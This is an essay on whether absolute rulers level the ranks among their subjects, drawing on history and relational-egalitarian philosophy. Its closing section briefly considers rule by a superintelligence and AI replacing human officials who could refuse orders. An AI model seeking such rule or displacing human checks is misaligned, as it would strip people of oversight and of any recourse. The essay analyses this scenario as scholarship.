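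Kings also raised money by selling offices that carried exemptions and privileges, so a successful merchant could buy his way out of the class he grew up in. Those who remained in that class competed over smaller distinctions. Tocqueville found the wigmakers of one town protesting that the bakers had been given precedence over them.

Becoming alike is different from becoming equal in the horizontal sense, which concerns power and rank. Still, a lord who no longer judged or policed his village had less power over it, even if he still collected his dues. Tocqueville thought this made the lords more hated, because the peasants were now paying them for nothing.

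### Handing the king his shirt

In *The Court Society* (1969), the sociologist Norbert Elias studied the nobles who went to live with the king. At Versailles, Louis XIV got out of bed each morning before an audience that entered in groups, in a fixed order. A prince or a great officer handed him his shirt. At bedtime he chose a courtier to hold the candlestick, an honour people talked about the next day. These tasks didn't require a nobleman, but they showed everyone how a man stood with the king, which affected how other courtiers treated him.

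Nobles who had once lived off their own lands and commanded their own followers now depended on Louis XIV for pensions and posts. They had lost nearly all their independent power, but the distinctions of rank among them were perhaps more elaborate than before, because the king could create a new one with a gesture as small as a nod.

Elias argued that Louis had good reason to keep the ranks apart. The old nobles and the rich officeholders of common origin were rivals, and each needed the king's support against the other. If either side had won, or if they had merged, the king would have faced a united upper class. He therefore had to stop the nobles from becoming strong, but it suited him to let them keep their rank. Jouvenel's king, by contrast, has no use for any rank below his own.

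Elias repeats a story from a later reign that shows how fixed these ranks had become. One winter morning Marie Antoinette stood undressed, waiting for her chemise. The maid gave it to a lady of honour, who had the right to hand it to the queen. Then a duchess with a stronger right came in, followed by the king's sister-in-law, whose right was stronger still. The chemise went from hand to hand while the queen shivered. She could presumably have taken it from the maid, but that would have offended three women whose standing depended on such rights.

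### Rome, Denmark and Russia

In AD 212 the emperor Caracalla made nearly all the free inhabitants of the Roman Empire citizens. The historian Cassius Dio, who disliked him, says Caracalla wanted more people to pay the taxes that fell on citizens. Citizenship had once been a valuable privilege. In the Book of Acts, the apostle Paul escapes a flogging by telling a centurion he is a Roman citizen. After 212 almost any free person could have said the same, and new citizens could also inherit under a Roman's will, which foreigners could not do.

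By then, however, citizenship no longer gave much protection against flogging. Caracalla's subjects shared an emperor and a citizenship, but the courts punished them according to rank. Peter Garnsey's *Social Status and Legal Privilege in the Roman Empire* (1970) describes how the upper orders, such as senators, town councillors and army veterans, received different punishments from everyone else. The emperor Hadrian had ruled a century before Caracalla that a man of standing who moved his neighbour's boundary stones should be exiled for a time, while a humbler man should get a beating and two years' hard labour. For graver crimes, the humbler man might be sent to the mines or thrown to wild beasts.

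Denmark is the clearest case of a king and commoners acting together. In 1660, after a ruinous war with Sweden, the nobles resisted paying a new tax. The clergy and the townsmen sided with King Frederick III, who became a hereditary monarch and soon an absolute one. The old nobility lost control of the high offices, and commoners gained the right to buy manors.

Robert Molesworth, a former English envoy, thought the Danes put up with absolutism partly because everyone suffered under it. CPH Post's *Bearing the brunt of British barbs since 1692* quotes his remark about their equal taxes: "what a comfort it is to the sufferers to be ill-used alike". *Robert Molesworth's An Account of Denmark as it was in 1692*, a study of how his book was received, calls the book a violent political pamphlet that used Denmark as a dreadful example for English readers. Molesworth exaggerated the equality, since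 owners of large estates paid no land tax on their home farms and collected the tax from their own tenants on the king's behalf.

In 1671 the next king, Christian V, created the titles of count and baron and issued an official order of ranks based largely on office. Peder Schumacher, a wine merchant's son who had drafted the law that made the king absolute, became Count Griffenfeld and the most powerful minister in the country. In 1676 his enemies brought him down. The king spared his life only once he was kneeling on the scaffold, then kept him in prison for over twenty years. Griffenfeld had always been nothing before the king, as Rousseau would say of a despot's favourites, but for several years hardly anyone in Denmark could safely offend him.

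Danish peasants gained little from the fall of the old nobles. In 1733 the absolute monarchy forbade most young rural men to leave the estate where they were born, which supplied the army with recruits and the landowners with cheap labour. The monarchy began to free them in 1788. The crown needed no parliament's consent for either measure, so the peasants' standing depended on which advisers it listened to.

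Peter the Great of Russia tied rank to service. His Table of Ranks of 1722 arranged military, civil and court posts in fourteen grades. A prince from an ancient family had no grade until he earned one, while a commoner who became an army officer, or reached the eighth grade of the civil service, became a noble. Peter thus acted as the source of honour, as Hobbes had wanted the sovereign to do. Anyone who claimed a higher place than his grade allowed, even during a church service, had to pay a fine of two months' salary.

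The table opened the nobility to talent, but an officer's children inherited the nobility he had earned. Peter also levelled people at the bottom in the way Jouvenel describes. Household slaves had not paid tax, so in 1723 he turned them into serfs, who did. Their masters became responsible for collecting the tax, which strengthened the masters' hold on all their serfs. In 1762 his grandson Peter III released the nobles from compulsory service, but they kept their serfs, whom they had been given partly in return for that service, until 1861.

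### The sultan's servants

Machiavelli thought that the Ottoman Empire avoided the problem of independent nobles. In *The Prince* (written in 1513), he says that the king of France is surrounded by barons with subjects of their own, while the sultan governs through servants. The sultan sends administrators to the provinces and "changes or recalls them at his pleasure". People in such a state regard only the ruler as their superior and obey others only as his officials. Many of these officials began as boys taken from Christian families in the Balkans. Jouvenel points out that they owed the sultan everything, unlike the Turkish nobles who had fought beside his ancestors.

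If Machiavelli was right, the sultan's people were subject almost exclusively to him, and his deputies had only borrowed power. Montesquieu's verdict on despotism relied on much the same picture, and other writers soon attacked it. *Montesquieu and the Despotism Debate*, a collection of readings, sets out the dispute. Luigi Marsigli, an Italian who knew Ottoman institutions well, wrote that military, religious and provincial bodies held the sultan in check. Voltaire pointed to inheritance laws, which subjects without property would not need. The French scholar Anquetil-Duperron argued that the Ottoman Empire, Persia and India all had laws and property rights that bound their rulers, and that travellers had mistaken abuses for the system. Volney later returned from the Ottoman provinces and reported arbitrary officials and insecure property, much as Montesquieu had.

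The critics seem to be right about the law. The many surviving Ottoman court registers show ordinary people suing each other over land and debts. Volney may still have been right about the provinces he visited, where the sultan often could not control his own governors. But neither account supports the claim that the sultan made his subjects equal. Marsigli described powerful bodies between the sultan and his people, and Volney described people at the mercy of the local pasha. Whichever of them was right, Christians and Jews lived under different terms from Muslims.

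The sultan's servants did not stay subservient either. The janissaries, the infantry corps recruited in the same way, began to enrol their own sons and go into trade. In 1622 they deposed Osman II, who was said to be planning to replace them, and he was killed soon afterwards. No sultan managed to destroy the corps for another two centuries.

### Dictators and land

It is easy to pick historical cases that suit an argument, so it helps to count cases instead. Land reforms are useful to count because owning land often gives people power over those who work on it, and governments keep records when they seize land.

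In the introduction to *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), the political scientist Michael Albertus reports that the most redistributive kind of land reform happens under autocracy, though one might expect poor voters to take land from the rich. He argues that such reform requires two conditions, and tests this explanation in *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America*. The ruler's supporters must be largely distinct from the landed elite, and there must be few institutions, such as courts and legislatures, that can block the ruler. Democracies often meet the first condition but not the second.

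A dictator with such supporters has two reasons to seize the elite's land. Doing so weakens people who might overthrow him, and it reassures those who put him in power, who may worry that he will drop them and make a deal with the old elite. He is much less likely to do that after he has taken the elite's estates.

Albertus's most detailed test, *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* (2015), examines Peru. In 1961, the largest 1 per cent of Peruvian landowners held 80 per cent of the private land. On many highland estates, indigenous families farmed small plots in exchange for labour, which the owner usually demanded when their own crops needed work. The families weren't free to leave, and the owner could take back their plots at any time. General Juan Velasco seized power in 1968 with a group of officers, most of them from poor provincial families. By 1980 the military government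 had taken about 15,000 properties, covering 45 per cent of all agricultural land.

Albertus compared the number of properties seized each year in 23 of Peru's departments, or regions. Seizures were about twice as common in departments where inequality in landholding was one standard deviation above the average as in those where it was one below. They were no more common where the rural poor were most numerous or, once he allowed for other factors, where guerrillas had fought in 1965. This suggests that the generals were mainly targeting the great landowners. He admits that simple dislike of the oligarchy would produce the same pattern, although the pattern continued under Velasco's less radical successor.

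The peasants on the seized estates gained in horizontal equality, because the owner could no longer order them into his fields. But the government left out most landless labourers and many indigenous communities, who had less power to cause trouble. It also put most of the land into large cooperatives, where it could monitor production and use technicians to restrain politically active members. Peasants who had escaped a landlord might therefore have to answer to a government agronomist instead. The army also doubled in size during this period.

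Not all autocrats redistributed land. Albertus expects little redistribution from a dictator whose supporters are landowners, and Augusto Pinochet in Chile gave land back to owners who had lost it under the previous government. In an earlier working paper, *Democracy and the Threat of Redistribution in Latin America*, Albertus found that from 1951 to 1990 authoritarian governments redistributed more heavily than democracies but also varied more, so a peasant who chose a dictator over democracy would have been taking a considerable risk.

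Recent work partly confirms this. Bagnall (2025), in *Land Reform and Political Change in the Postcolonial World*, counted 123 land reforms in 101 countries between 1945 and 2020.

| Government at the start of the reform | Reforms | Of these, run mainly by the state, typically by seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 46 | 23 |
| Mixed | 44 | 12 |
| Democracy | 33 | 2 |

These totals are weak evidence of how willing each kind of government was to reform, because they don't allow for how many countries were autocracies at the time. Among countries with at most one reform, Bagnall found that 74 per cent of the autocracies had carried one out, compared with 67 per cent of the democracies. The two differed much more in how they carried out reform, which fits Albertus's point about institutions that block seizures. The 18 countries that never reformed were also disproportionately authoritarian,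 so autocracies are common at both extremes.

*On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022) notes, however, that democracies typically redistribute income every year through taxes and benefits and leave the ownership of wealth largely unchanged. Measuring only land redistribution therefore makes them look less egalitarian than they are. For example, a farm labourer with unemployment pay can leave a bad employer even if that employer still owns all the land nearby.

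Redistributing land to make people more equal can also reduce farm output. In *Redistributive Land Reforms, Agricultural Productivity, and Structural Change*, Mitra, Shifa and colleagues (2026) found that redistributive reforms substantially reduced output per hectare, and that the harm was greater when governments repeated them. They suggest that repeated redistribution makes farmers feel less secure in owning their land. Their abstract doesn't compare autocracies with democracies, but a ruler whom no court can stop would struggle to convince farmers that a redistribution will be the last.

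### Which conditions did rulers meet?

Strong rulers have often made some of their subjects more equal, usually by removing hereditary lords or reducing their powers. But none of these rulers met all four conditions under which a common superior would leave his subjects with no power over one another.

Strong rulers came closest to exclusive subjection, in which people have no superior but the ruler. Louis XIV's nobles no longer had private armies, and Velasco also took the landowners' estates. But most rulers tried to remove only the powers that competed with their own. Kings cared more about whether barons could raise troops than whether landlords could evict tenants, so economic power usually survived.

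Rulers put their subjects on equal terms when this served their own interests, especially in raising taxes. Peter wanted slaves to pay tax and Caracalla apparently wanted provincials to, and both abolished an old distinction to collect it. When a ruler needed a particular group's support, he tended to offer that group better terms than everyone else. French nobles got their tax exemption this way, and the nobles of Brandenburg got control over their peasants.

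Rulers found it much harder to keep their deputies from gaining lasting power of their own. They could dismiss or imprison any single official, as happened to Griffenfeld, but they could not dismiss all of them at once, because they had nobody else to do the work. Officials could use this dependence to turn their posts into property. From 1604, French officeholders could pay the king an annual fee for the right to pass their posts to their heirs. Jouvenel saw the same pattern in ancient Egypt and the late Roman Empire, where officials replaced the old nobility and then became a new one. He expected the ruler to then attack the new nobles, and the process to begin again.

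No ruler here seems to have come close to meeting the last condition, that no subject has special influence over the superior. Louis XIV's chief valet, Alexandre Bontemps, held no great office of state, but he carried the king's secret messages and arranged private audiences, and dukes were careful to be polite to him. Some kings tried to be accessible to everyone by accepting petitions from any subject. But a king could read only so many in a day, so people sought the favor of whoever chose which ones he read.

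## Do relational egalitarians object to the ruler or to ranks among the ruled?

Relational egalitarians disagree about how bad it would be for people to be equals under a common ruler, and some don't object to a ruler merely because he has more power than everyone else. In *Equality and Hierarchy*, the political philosopher Jonathan Wolff quotes Bertolt Brecht's line that the worker "Wants no servants underfoot. And no boss overhead" as one of several images of social equality. Tocqueville's country where everyone is equal "save one" meets only the first of these wishes, since no subject has a servant but they all have the same boss.

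### Members and outsiders

Anderson and Samuel Scheffler, another leading relational egalitarian, both connect social equality with moral equality in passages quoted in *Moral equality and social hierarchy* (van Wietmarschen 2024). Anderson writes that all competent adults are equally able to take moral responsibility, cooperate on just terms and pursue their own idea of a good life, and that there are "no natural slaves, plebeians, or aristocrats." Scheffler writes that everyone's life is equally important, and that society should be a cooperative arrangement whose members all have the same social standing.

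Neither Anderson nor Scheffler could accept an ordinary king. Anderson thinks that hierarchies of command are themselves a form of social inequality. Democratic officials give commands too, but she argues that accountability makes them the citizens' agents, so they don't form a separate class of rulers. Scheffler, as quoted in *Democracy and Social Equality* (Cox 2022), presumes that everyone in an egalitarian relationship is "equally entitled to participate in decisions" made within it. A king who belongs to the society and decides everything denies the other members that entitlement.

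It is less clear what Scheffler and Anderson would say about a ruler from outside. A colony's governor might live in a distant capital, never meet the colonists and send them decrees. Scheffler's presumption covers the participants in a relationship, and the governor may not be one. Read literally, it could allow the colonists to be a society of equals as long as they had equal shares in whatever the governor left undecided. But Scheffler could object that people who carry out decrees from abroad are hardly running a cooperative arrangement of their own. Anderson could object more easily, because she says that equals do not live at the mercy of others' wills, and she doesn't require those others to live nearby. Still, the distinctions she rejects, such as those of family, race and gender, mostly arise between people who share a society, and neither she nor Scheffler seems to have had such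 a governor in mind.

Anderson's objection to rulers may also be less direct than it looks. Viehoff (2019), in *Power and Equality*, suggests that she can be read as requiring only that officials serve the public interest. On this reading, people need votes to ensure that everyone's interests count equally in deciding what the public interest is. If a ruler could reliably count everyone's interests equally without elections, Anderson would have one less reason to object to him. She could still point out that his subjects have to take his reliability on trust.

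### The people behind the state

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues that each of us has a claim against standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. He treats this claim as basic, so it doesn't depend on the superior harming anyone or having more money.

For Kolodny, a hierarchy consists of asymmetries of power, authority or regard. A master has more power than a maid if he can dismiss her and she can't dismiss him. A steward has more authority if people generally do what he tells them, whether or not he has a right to tell them. Someone receives more regard if others show him more respect and courtesy and are readier to serve his interests, as when everyone in the kitchen rises for the butler.

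Many such asymmetries are harmless, and Kolodny lists "tempering factors" that explain why. One is that the power is limited in where it applies or what it covers. A flight attendant can order passengers to sit down, but only on the plane, and a teacher can set homework but can't tell pupils whom to marry. An asymmetry is also tempered if the person below can easily leave, or if the two people meet as equals in some other part of their lives.

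Kolodny restricts inferiority to relations between human beings. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, a set of replies to critics, Kolodny (2025) says that even if groups can have claims of their own, "only natural individuals can stand in relations of inferiority and superiority". According to Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, Kolodny thinks it would be "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body. For example, a Dane can rank below a duke, but it makes little sense to say that he ranks below Denmark.

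Kolodny thinks that we have a complaint against the state, although it would seem to follow that a state, however powerful, is nobody's superior. His reason is that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, a review of the book, takes this remark to locate the problem in the hierarchy between persons that the state threatens to create. For example, if a tax office sends me a demand, some official decided to send it, and another can have my furniture taken away. I may be beneath these officials even though I am not beneath the office itself.

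Kolodny thinks three further tempering factors can prevent this. Impersonal reasons must justify the office, officials must have no more discretion than those reasons require, and the people subject to the office must have an equal opportunity to influence how officials use it. A tax inspector's office could satisfy all three. Her office exists to fund public services, she applies a published schedule instead of charging what she likes, and I have as much chance as anyone else to get the schedule changed, so I am hardly obeying her when I pay.

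Equal influence matters only if citizens actually control the officials. Wilson (2024), in a review of Kolodny's *The Pecking Order*, explains that citizens as a body must be able to choose who holds office, overrule what officials do and give them directives that they follow. If citizens control the officials and no citizen has more influence over this body than any other, then nobody is above anybody else. Wilson wonders whether this works between elections, since Kolodny allows representatives to more or less ignore their constituents until the next vote.

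In Tocqueville's country, the subjects are equal in having no influence over the government. Kolodny's condition still fails, but only because it compares each subject with *any* other individual, including the ruler. Each subject therefore has a complaint against the ruler but not against the other subjects.

Letting subjects elect their ruler would not be enough. Sharp points out that a million bondsmen who together choose their next master are still bondsmen, and that an elected absolute monarch would not be his social equal. He thinks Kolodny can agree, because Kolodny wants influence to continue through regular elections and the other factors to hold as well. In 2014, Kolodny argued that full social equality required democracy, but his book leaves open whether the other factors could together be enough without elections. So he might accept a ruler who held office for impersonal reasons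 and had almost no discretion, like a judge with a very detailed code, though it is questionable whether such a person would be ruling at all.

Kolodny might also accept a ruler who did nothing. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, discusses a giant who could interfere with a whole village but doesn't want to, and has gone to live on a nearby hill. On Icardi's reading of Kolodny, the giant is not the villagers' superior because he doesn't exercise his power, although republicans would say that he still dominates them. On Pettit's reading, the giant would also be their superior if he welcomed his advantage, or if the villagers started bringing him presents out of fear.

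If, on Kolodny's account, citizens' control over a tax inspector prevents her from being my superior, then a single ruler's control over his deputies should also prevent them from being superior to his other subjects. A steward who could only read out the master's schedule of fines would not be the maid's superior, and she would be under the master alone. But this requires deputies with almost no discretion, and Montesquieu's pasha, who beats whichever litigant he pleases, has a great deal.

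### Ranks without power over anyone

Kolodny's critics have asked whether someone can be inferior without having a particular superior. Icardi thinks so, and gives the example of an unemployed person, who has no employer but is still low in the social hierarchy. She follows the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, who argues that sexist or racist norms can disempower people even when no particular person dominates them.

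Kolodny replies by distinguishing power *over* someone from power *in comparison with* someone. He imagines a society without taxis where drivers sometimes give lifts to hitchhikers but, because of prejudice, never to Black ones. A White hitchhiker has no power over a Black one, and a driver who refuses a lift isn't interfering with anybody. But White hitchhikers can get drivers to do something that Black hitchhikers can't, so they have more power in comparison. Caste works the same way on a larger scale. A person of low caste may have no single master, but each member of the higher caste counts as his superior.

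So a ruler who stopped his subjects from having any power over one another might still not make them equals in Kolodny's sense. An absolute king could rule all the hitchhikers and forbid them to command, hit or cheat each other, and drivers would still stop for only some of them.

A ruler can also create a rank without changing anybody's power. In another of Kolodny's examples, the law prescribes harsher and more condemning punishments for assaults on White people than for assaults on Black people, but the two punishments deter equally well, so Black people are in no more danger. The law still expresses less regard for them, and Kolodny counts this as an objectionable difference in status. A ruler who wants equal subjects therefore has to show them equal regard as well as protect them equally well.

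Being equally unable to change the rules doesn't make people equals either. Sofia Alexandratos, another critic, thinks Kolodny neglects the shared customs and symbols within which people deal with each other. Kolodny answers that even if everyone is equally powerless to influence these, they may still give some people more power, authority or regard than others. This could easily happen under a despot who forbids all politics but leaves old customs alone.

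Kolodny objects to both the ruler and ranks among the ruled because, in each case, one person stands beneath another with too little to temper the hierarchy. A subject who has a complaint against a higher-ranking neighbour keeps it when a king is placed above them both, and gains a second complaint against the king.

### Two kinds of equals

Viehoff thinks that relational egalitarians have two different ideals in mind, a society without castes and a friendship between equals. Two servants can be friends as equals even though both are "below" their master, so the second ideal can be met without the first. He argues that equal power is part of the ideal of friendship but isn't required for a society without castes.

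Viehoff compares doctors with lords to show what makes a caste. In one society, doctors on duty may park where others may not, and everybody has to get out of the way when they turn on a flashing light. In another, lords have the same privileges for their carriages. Only the lords are social superiors, which Viehoff attributes to how each society justifies the privileges. People move aside for a doctor because anyone might need one, a reason in which everyone's interests count equally, whereas they move aside for a lord because he supposedly matters more than they do.

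Viehoff then applies this to political power. In his example, two nomadic tribes are in conflict over hunting grounds but can't easily send each other envoys. A woman from one tribe happens to meet someone from the other, and they negotiate a long list of rules. Her tribe didn't authorise her and may not like all the rules, but it follows them because it might not get another chance for years. She has had more political power than anyone else in the tribe, yet nobody would call her its social superior. Viehoff also says that he once knew his local member of parliament fairly well. The MP had power that Viehoff lacked, and neither Viehoff nor the voters really controlled him, but Viehoff never felt he was dealing with a superior.

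On this view, whether Tocqueville's master is above his subjects in the relevant sense depends on why they obey him. He is if they obey him because of his royal blood, but not if they obey him because somebody has to decide and they think that everyone's interests, counted equally, favour his doing it. Hobbes's sovereign passes this test rather well, since Hobbes justifies the sovereign's power by everyone's need for peace and denies that the sovereign is a better kind of being.

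This seems too easy on rulers, since most can offer some explanation of how they rule for the good of all. Viehoff can answer that the explanation has to make sense to the people who live under the rules, which it doesn't if the king's horses are fed before the peasants. But a dictator who lives modestly might meet this test, and Viehoff would say only that the dictator's subjects may have some other complaint about his power.

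The test is no stricter about ranks among the ruled than about the ruler. In Kirby's terms, the kind master who put the steward in charge for everyone's good respected their equal worth but not their equal authority, and the test likewise requires respect only for equal worth.

Friendship is more demanding, because friends should decide together what their relationship is like, or at least take turns. Viehoff describes a couple who disagree about whether to invite a neighbour to their party. If one of them regularly settles such matters alone, the marriage falls short as a relationship of equals, even if his judgment is usually better.

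Viehoff sees no reason in principle why fellow citizens couldn't have a relationship like this, even if there are millions of them and most never meet. But it requires them to value one another and their relationship, and where they don't, the demand for equal power lapses.

Suppose that the subjects in Tocqueville's country do value one another. None of them has more power than the others over their common life, so in that respect they are like equal friends. But they have almost nothing to decide together. They are like a couple who live with the husband's father, who decides where they live, what they eat and how they bring up the children. Neither spouse rules the other, but little is left in their marriage for them to decide as equals. On this ideal, the father wrongs them mainly by taking over what they should be doing themselves, and less by standing above them.

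The father could escape this complaint by making his children stop caring about each other. Tocqueville expected despots to try this with their subjects. On Viehoff's account, a despot who succeeded would destroy both his subjects' wish to share power and their claim to share it. A critic could fairly take this as a reason not to base the case against despots on friendship alone.

### The man with two votes

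Ryan Cox goes further than Viehoff and argues that unequal political power is never in itself a failure to relate as equals. He imagines an otherwise perfect democracy whose faulty voting machines count votes twice for people whose names begin with N to Z and once for everyone else. Nobody knows about the fault, and it never changes a result. The people whose votes count twice have more power than their neighbours, but Cox thinks it would be odd to call them their neighbours' superiors.

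Kolodny could accept this under his 2014 theory, on which greater power is objectionable only in people who aren't firmly disposed to refrain from using it. People who don't know that they have an extra vote may be firmly disposed not to use it. Cox therefore adds a programmer who rigs the machines and secretly tells the people with double votes that they have them. None of them knows who the others are, and the scheme will collapse if any of them talks. They keep voting twice, more out of indifference than malice. Cox thinks that they still don't relate to anyone as superiors.

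In Cox's last case, everyone believes that some people officially have two votes, and others bow to those people and flatter them. In fact, the programmer has made the machines count every vote once. Cox thinks the society would be no more unequal if the machines worked as people believe, because the belief is enough to cause the harm. He concludes that unequal power is bad for social equality when people can use it to extract "consideration", by which he means responses such as deference and fawning. He calls this the extraction theory.

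On the extraction theory, whether Tocqueville's master is a superior depends entirely on how his subjects behave towards him. Cox discusses a similar case of Kolodny's, a society run by ascetic warriors who give everyone their due and take no more than their own share. Kolodny finds it obvious that the warriors are a superior class. Cox replies that we think so only because we imagine people deferring to them. But he admits that people with great political power would be strongly tempted to extract deference, so he expects rulers to be superiors in practice.

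Wolff gives a reason to expect this even of rulers who don't ask for deference. He suggests that if people know John is an excellent doctor, they may also listen to him more carefully about politics and offer him a better seat at a community event. He also quotes the philosopher Marilyn Frye, who thought that differences in power always show in who has access to whom. An American president can reach almost anybody, but almost nobody can reach him. Even if a ruler forbade bowing, everyone might still come when he called, and he might never have to go to them.

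Cox's examples are less convincing against Kolodny than they first appear, because the extra votes never change a result, whereas a ruler's power does. Kolodny replies that people who discovered a secret superior would complain about the years before they found out, when nobody was deferring to anyone. This seems right. If villagers learned that one family had fixed every election for thirty years, they would object even though they had never deferred to that family.

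Cox discusses a similar case, in which a secret society such as the Illuminati controls the votes. He agrees that this would be objectionable, but not because its members would be social superiors. He argues that their control would be just as bad if they belonged to another society and ruled from a distance, in which case the problem couldn't be how members of one society relate to each other. If he is right, the governor in the distant capital isn't the colonists' social superior either, though they may have other good reasons to get rid of him. But the colonists may be quite sure that the governor is above them, and if they are right, someone from another country can be a social superior.

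### Power without rank

Han van Wietmarschen treats whether a hierarchy exists as a sociological question, to be settled before asking whether the hierarchy is wrong. He first proposed in *What is social hierarchy?* that a hierarchy is a set of social norms that require people to value some members of a group more than others. The norms may require admiration, as for a renowned professor, or obedience, as for a sergeant. They apply in a particular setting, so a sergeant who ranks above a private in the army need not rank above him at a chess club.

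A difference in power alone is therefore not a hierarchy. If a conqueror's subjects obey him only because his soldiers would otherwise shoot them, he has no rank in their society. He acquires one if they come to think that people ought to obey and honour him. So Tocqueville's master ranks above his subjects if they have norms of this kind about him, and otherwise he only has power over them.

This account also changes how we should judge the kings who weakened their nobles. A French lord who no longer governed his village, but whom people were still expected to honour, had lost power without losing his place in the hierarchy. Kolodny would count the loss of power as progress towards equality, but van Wietmarschen would do so only if it eventually changed what people thought they owed a lord.

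Van Wietmarschen doesn't think every hierarchy violates moral equality, because some serve important purposes or are easy to avoid. He is sympathetic to the view that every hierarchy is open to some objection, perhaps a very slight one, but says he knows of no argument for it. He also thinks moral equality requires more than the absence of hierarchy. People who share a society need norms that give each of them an equal status as a person who matters morally.

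The subjects of an absolute ruler could have norms of recognising one another as equals, but the ruler can't produce these norms just by taking away everyone's weapons and titles. Two subjects who ignore each other in the street have no hierarchy between them, but they have no recognised standing as equals either.

Van Wietmarschen's account implies that a conqueror and the people he terrorises are in no hierarchy, which is hard to accept. Van Wietmarschen can reply that terrorising people is wrong for other reasons, and that it is useful to have separate words for separate things. But someone who asks whether people are equals under a conqueror probably wants to know about his soldiers too. Kolodny's account answers more of that question because it includes power as well as regard.

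### Counting unequal pairs

If inequality between ruler and subjects and inequality among subjects both matter, the obvious way to compare them is to count unequal pairs of people. When 100 people are ranked with no ties, every pair is unequal, which gives 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 unequal pairs. If a ruler then makes the 100 equal to one another, only the 100 pairs that include him are unequal. If he keeps the ranking and places himself above it, there are 5,050.

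This count gives two misleading figures: a ruler who makes his subjects equal to one another removes about 98 per cent of the inequality, and one who leaves their ranks in place adds about 2 per cent.

A pair of people can't have a complaint of its own. Kolodny says that any objection to a social structure must be one that some individual has on their own behalf, so we should look at how many superiors each individual has. Of the 100 people, 98 have fewer superiors than before, including the woman at the bottom of the ladder, who had 99 and now has one. The person on the second rung from the top still has one superior, though a different one. The person at the top had none and now has one.

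If everyone has a claim against having a superior, so does the person who used to be on top, who now has one for the first time. She didn't forfeit that claim by once having had inferiors herself. But she can't fairly complain about losing her 99 inferiors, since they had a claim against being inferior to her.

The count also gives every pair equal weight. One superior might be able to make me step off the pavement, while another can have me killed, and I would accept several of the first kind to get rid of the second. Even hierarchies with the same number of ranks can differ in how many orders reach the person at the bottom. In an army, an order may pass from the general down through every rank, so the private has many superiors but receives one order, whereas a boy whom 99 villagers can each send on errands may receive 99.

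The figure of 5,050 unequal pairs also leaves out what the ruler has done to the ranks among the subjects. Hobbes's sovereign punishes a duke who beats a cobbler, whereas the elector of Brandenburg confirmed his nobles' power over their peasants, yet the number of unequal pairs could be the same in both cases.

### Measuring complaints

The philosopher Larry Temkin developed a more careful method in *Inequality* (1993). He measures how bad an inequality is by the complaints of the people who are worse off. Cowell and Ebert, economists who apply his approach to incomes, explain that the size of a person's complaint depends on whether she compares herself with the best-off person, with everyone who is better off than she is, or with the average.

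Temkin devised these measures for distributions of things like welfare and income. Standing doesn't come in amounts, and being someone's servant requires a relationship with them, whereas two people can have unequal incomes without ever having heard of each other. To use his measures, we have to pretend that standing comes in units. Suppose the ladder runs from 1 unit at the bottom to 100 at the top, and the ruler has 1,000. If he levels his subjects, he takes away their powers over one another and leaves each of them with 1. The table shows the total of everyone's complaints.

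| | Unequal pairs | Compared with the best-off person | Compared with everyone better off | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder without a ruler | 4,950 | 4,950 | 166,650 | 1,250 |
| Ruler over 100 equals | 100 | 99,900 | 99,900 | 989 |
| Ruler above the intact ladder | 5,050 | 94,950 | 261,600 | 1,764 |

Whether the ruler improves matters by levelling his subjects depends on the measure used. If people compare themselves with everyone above them, he improves matters, since the total falls from 166,650 to 99,900. If they compare themselves only with the best-off person, he makes things about twenty times worse. Measured by the average, he improves matters modestly.

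Removing ranks also does not in itself reduce the total when each person is compared with the best-off person. The total is a little lower if the ruler leaves the ladder in place than if he levels everyone to the bottom, because the people on the upper rungs stay slightly closer to him. If he had levelled everyone to the middle, at 50.5 units, the total would have been 94,950, the same as with the ladder intact. So anyone who measures complaints in this way and adds them up objects to the ruler but is indifferent to how a given amount of standing is divided among the ruled. Someone who compares each person with everybody above her objects to both the ruler and the ranks, as Kolodny does.

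Whether the woman at the bottom has gained depends on whom we compare her with. Her complaint has risen from 99 units to 999 if we compare her only with the best-off person, but it has fallen from 4,950, the sum of her 99 gaps, to 999 if we compare her with everyone above her. She would probably want to know what the ruler can do to her before choosing between these comparisons.

Even on the comparison that favours the ruler, he is worse than the ladder if he is powerful enough. With 100 equal subjects, the total is 100 times the gap between him and each of them, so it passes the ladder's 166,650 when the gap exceeds 1,666.5 units. If his power kept growing, the harm would grow without limit, while the benefit of removing the ladder would stay the same.

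That result assumes that a gap twice as large is twice as bad, which is doubtful for rank. A slave whose master can already have him killed doesn't become twice as much a slave when the master doubles his guards. Perhaps once a ruler is strong enough to do as he likes with everyone, more power doesn't lower his subjects' standing any further. In that case, however much stronger he became, it would still matter just as much whether he had left the ranks among his subjects in place.

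## Would rule by a superintelligence make humans more equal to one another?

Strong rulers left ranks among their subjects partly because they had limited time and needed people to carry out their orders. A superintelligence might have neither limitation, so it could come closer than any king to leaving its subjects with no power over one another, provided no human directed it.

### Replacing the steward

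French officeholders and Ottoman janissaries turned their posts into something like family property, and their rulers could not dismiss them all at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains that a government might prefer AI systems because, as long as it keeps control of them, they don't build up power of their own, take bribes or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A state that ran on them might have less petty corruption, less crime and more efficient public services.

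People ruled by a superintelligence might also have fewer human superiors. A human tax inspector can go easy on her friends and make trouble for people she dislikes, but if a machine does her job, no human has that power over another. In the household, this would be like replacing the steward with a clock that docks a day's wages from anyone who comes late. A maid could still lose her wages, but no other servant would decide whether she did.

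The clock will also dock her wages when the master is unreasonable, whereas a steward might have let it pass. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed human agents, who could refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrew the government. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, likewise expect automated security and surveillance to let a regime survive without support from the elite or the public. With such machines, the queen of the protected country would no longer need soldiers who might side with the juries against her.

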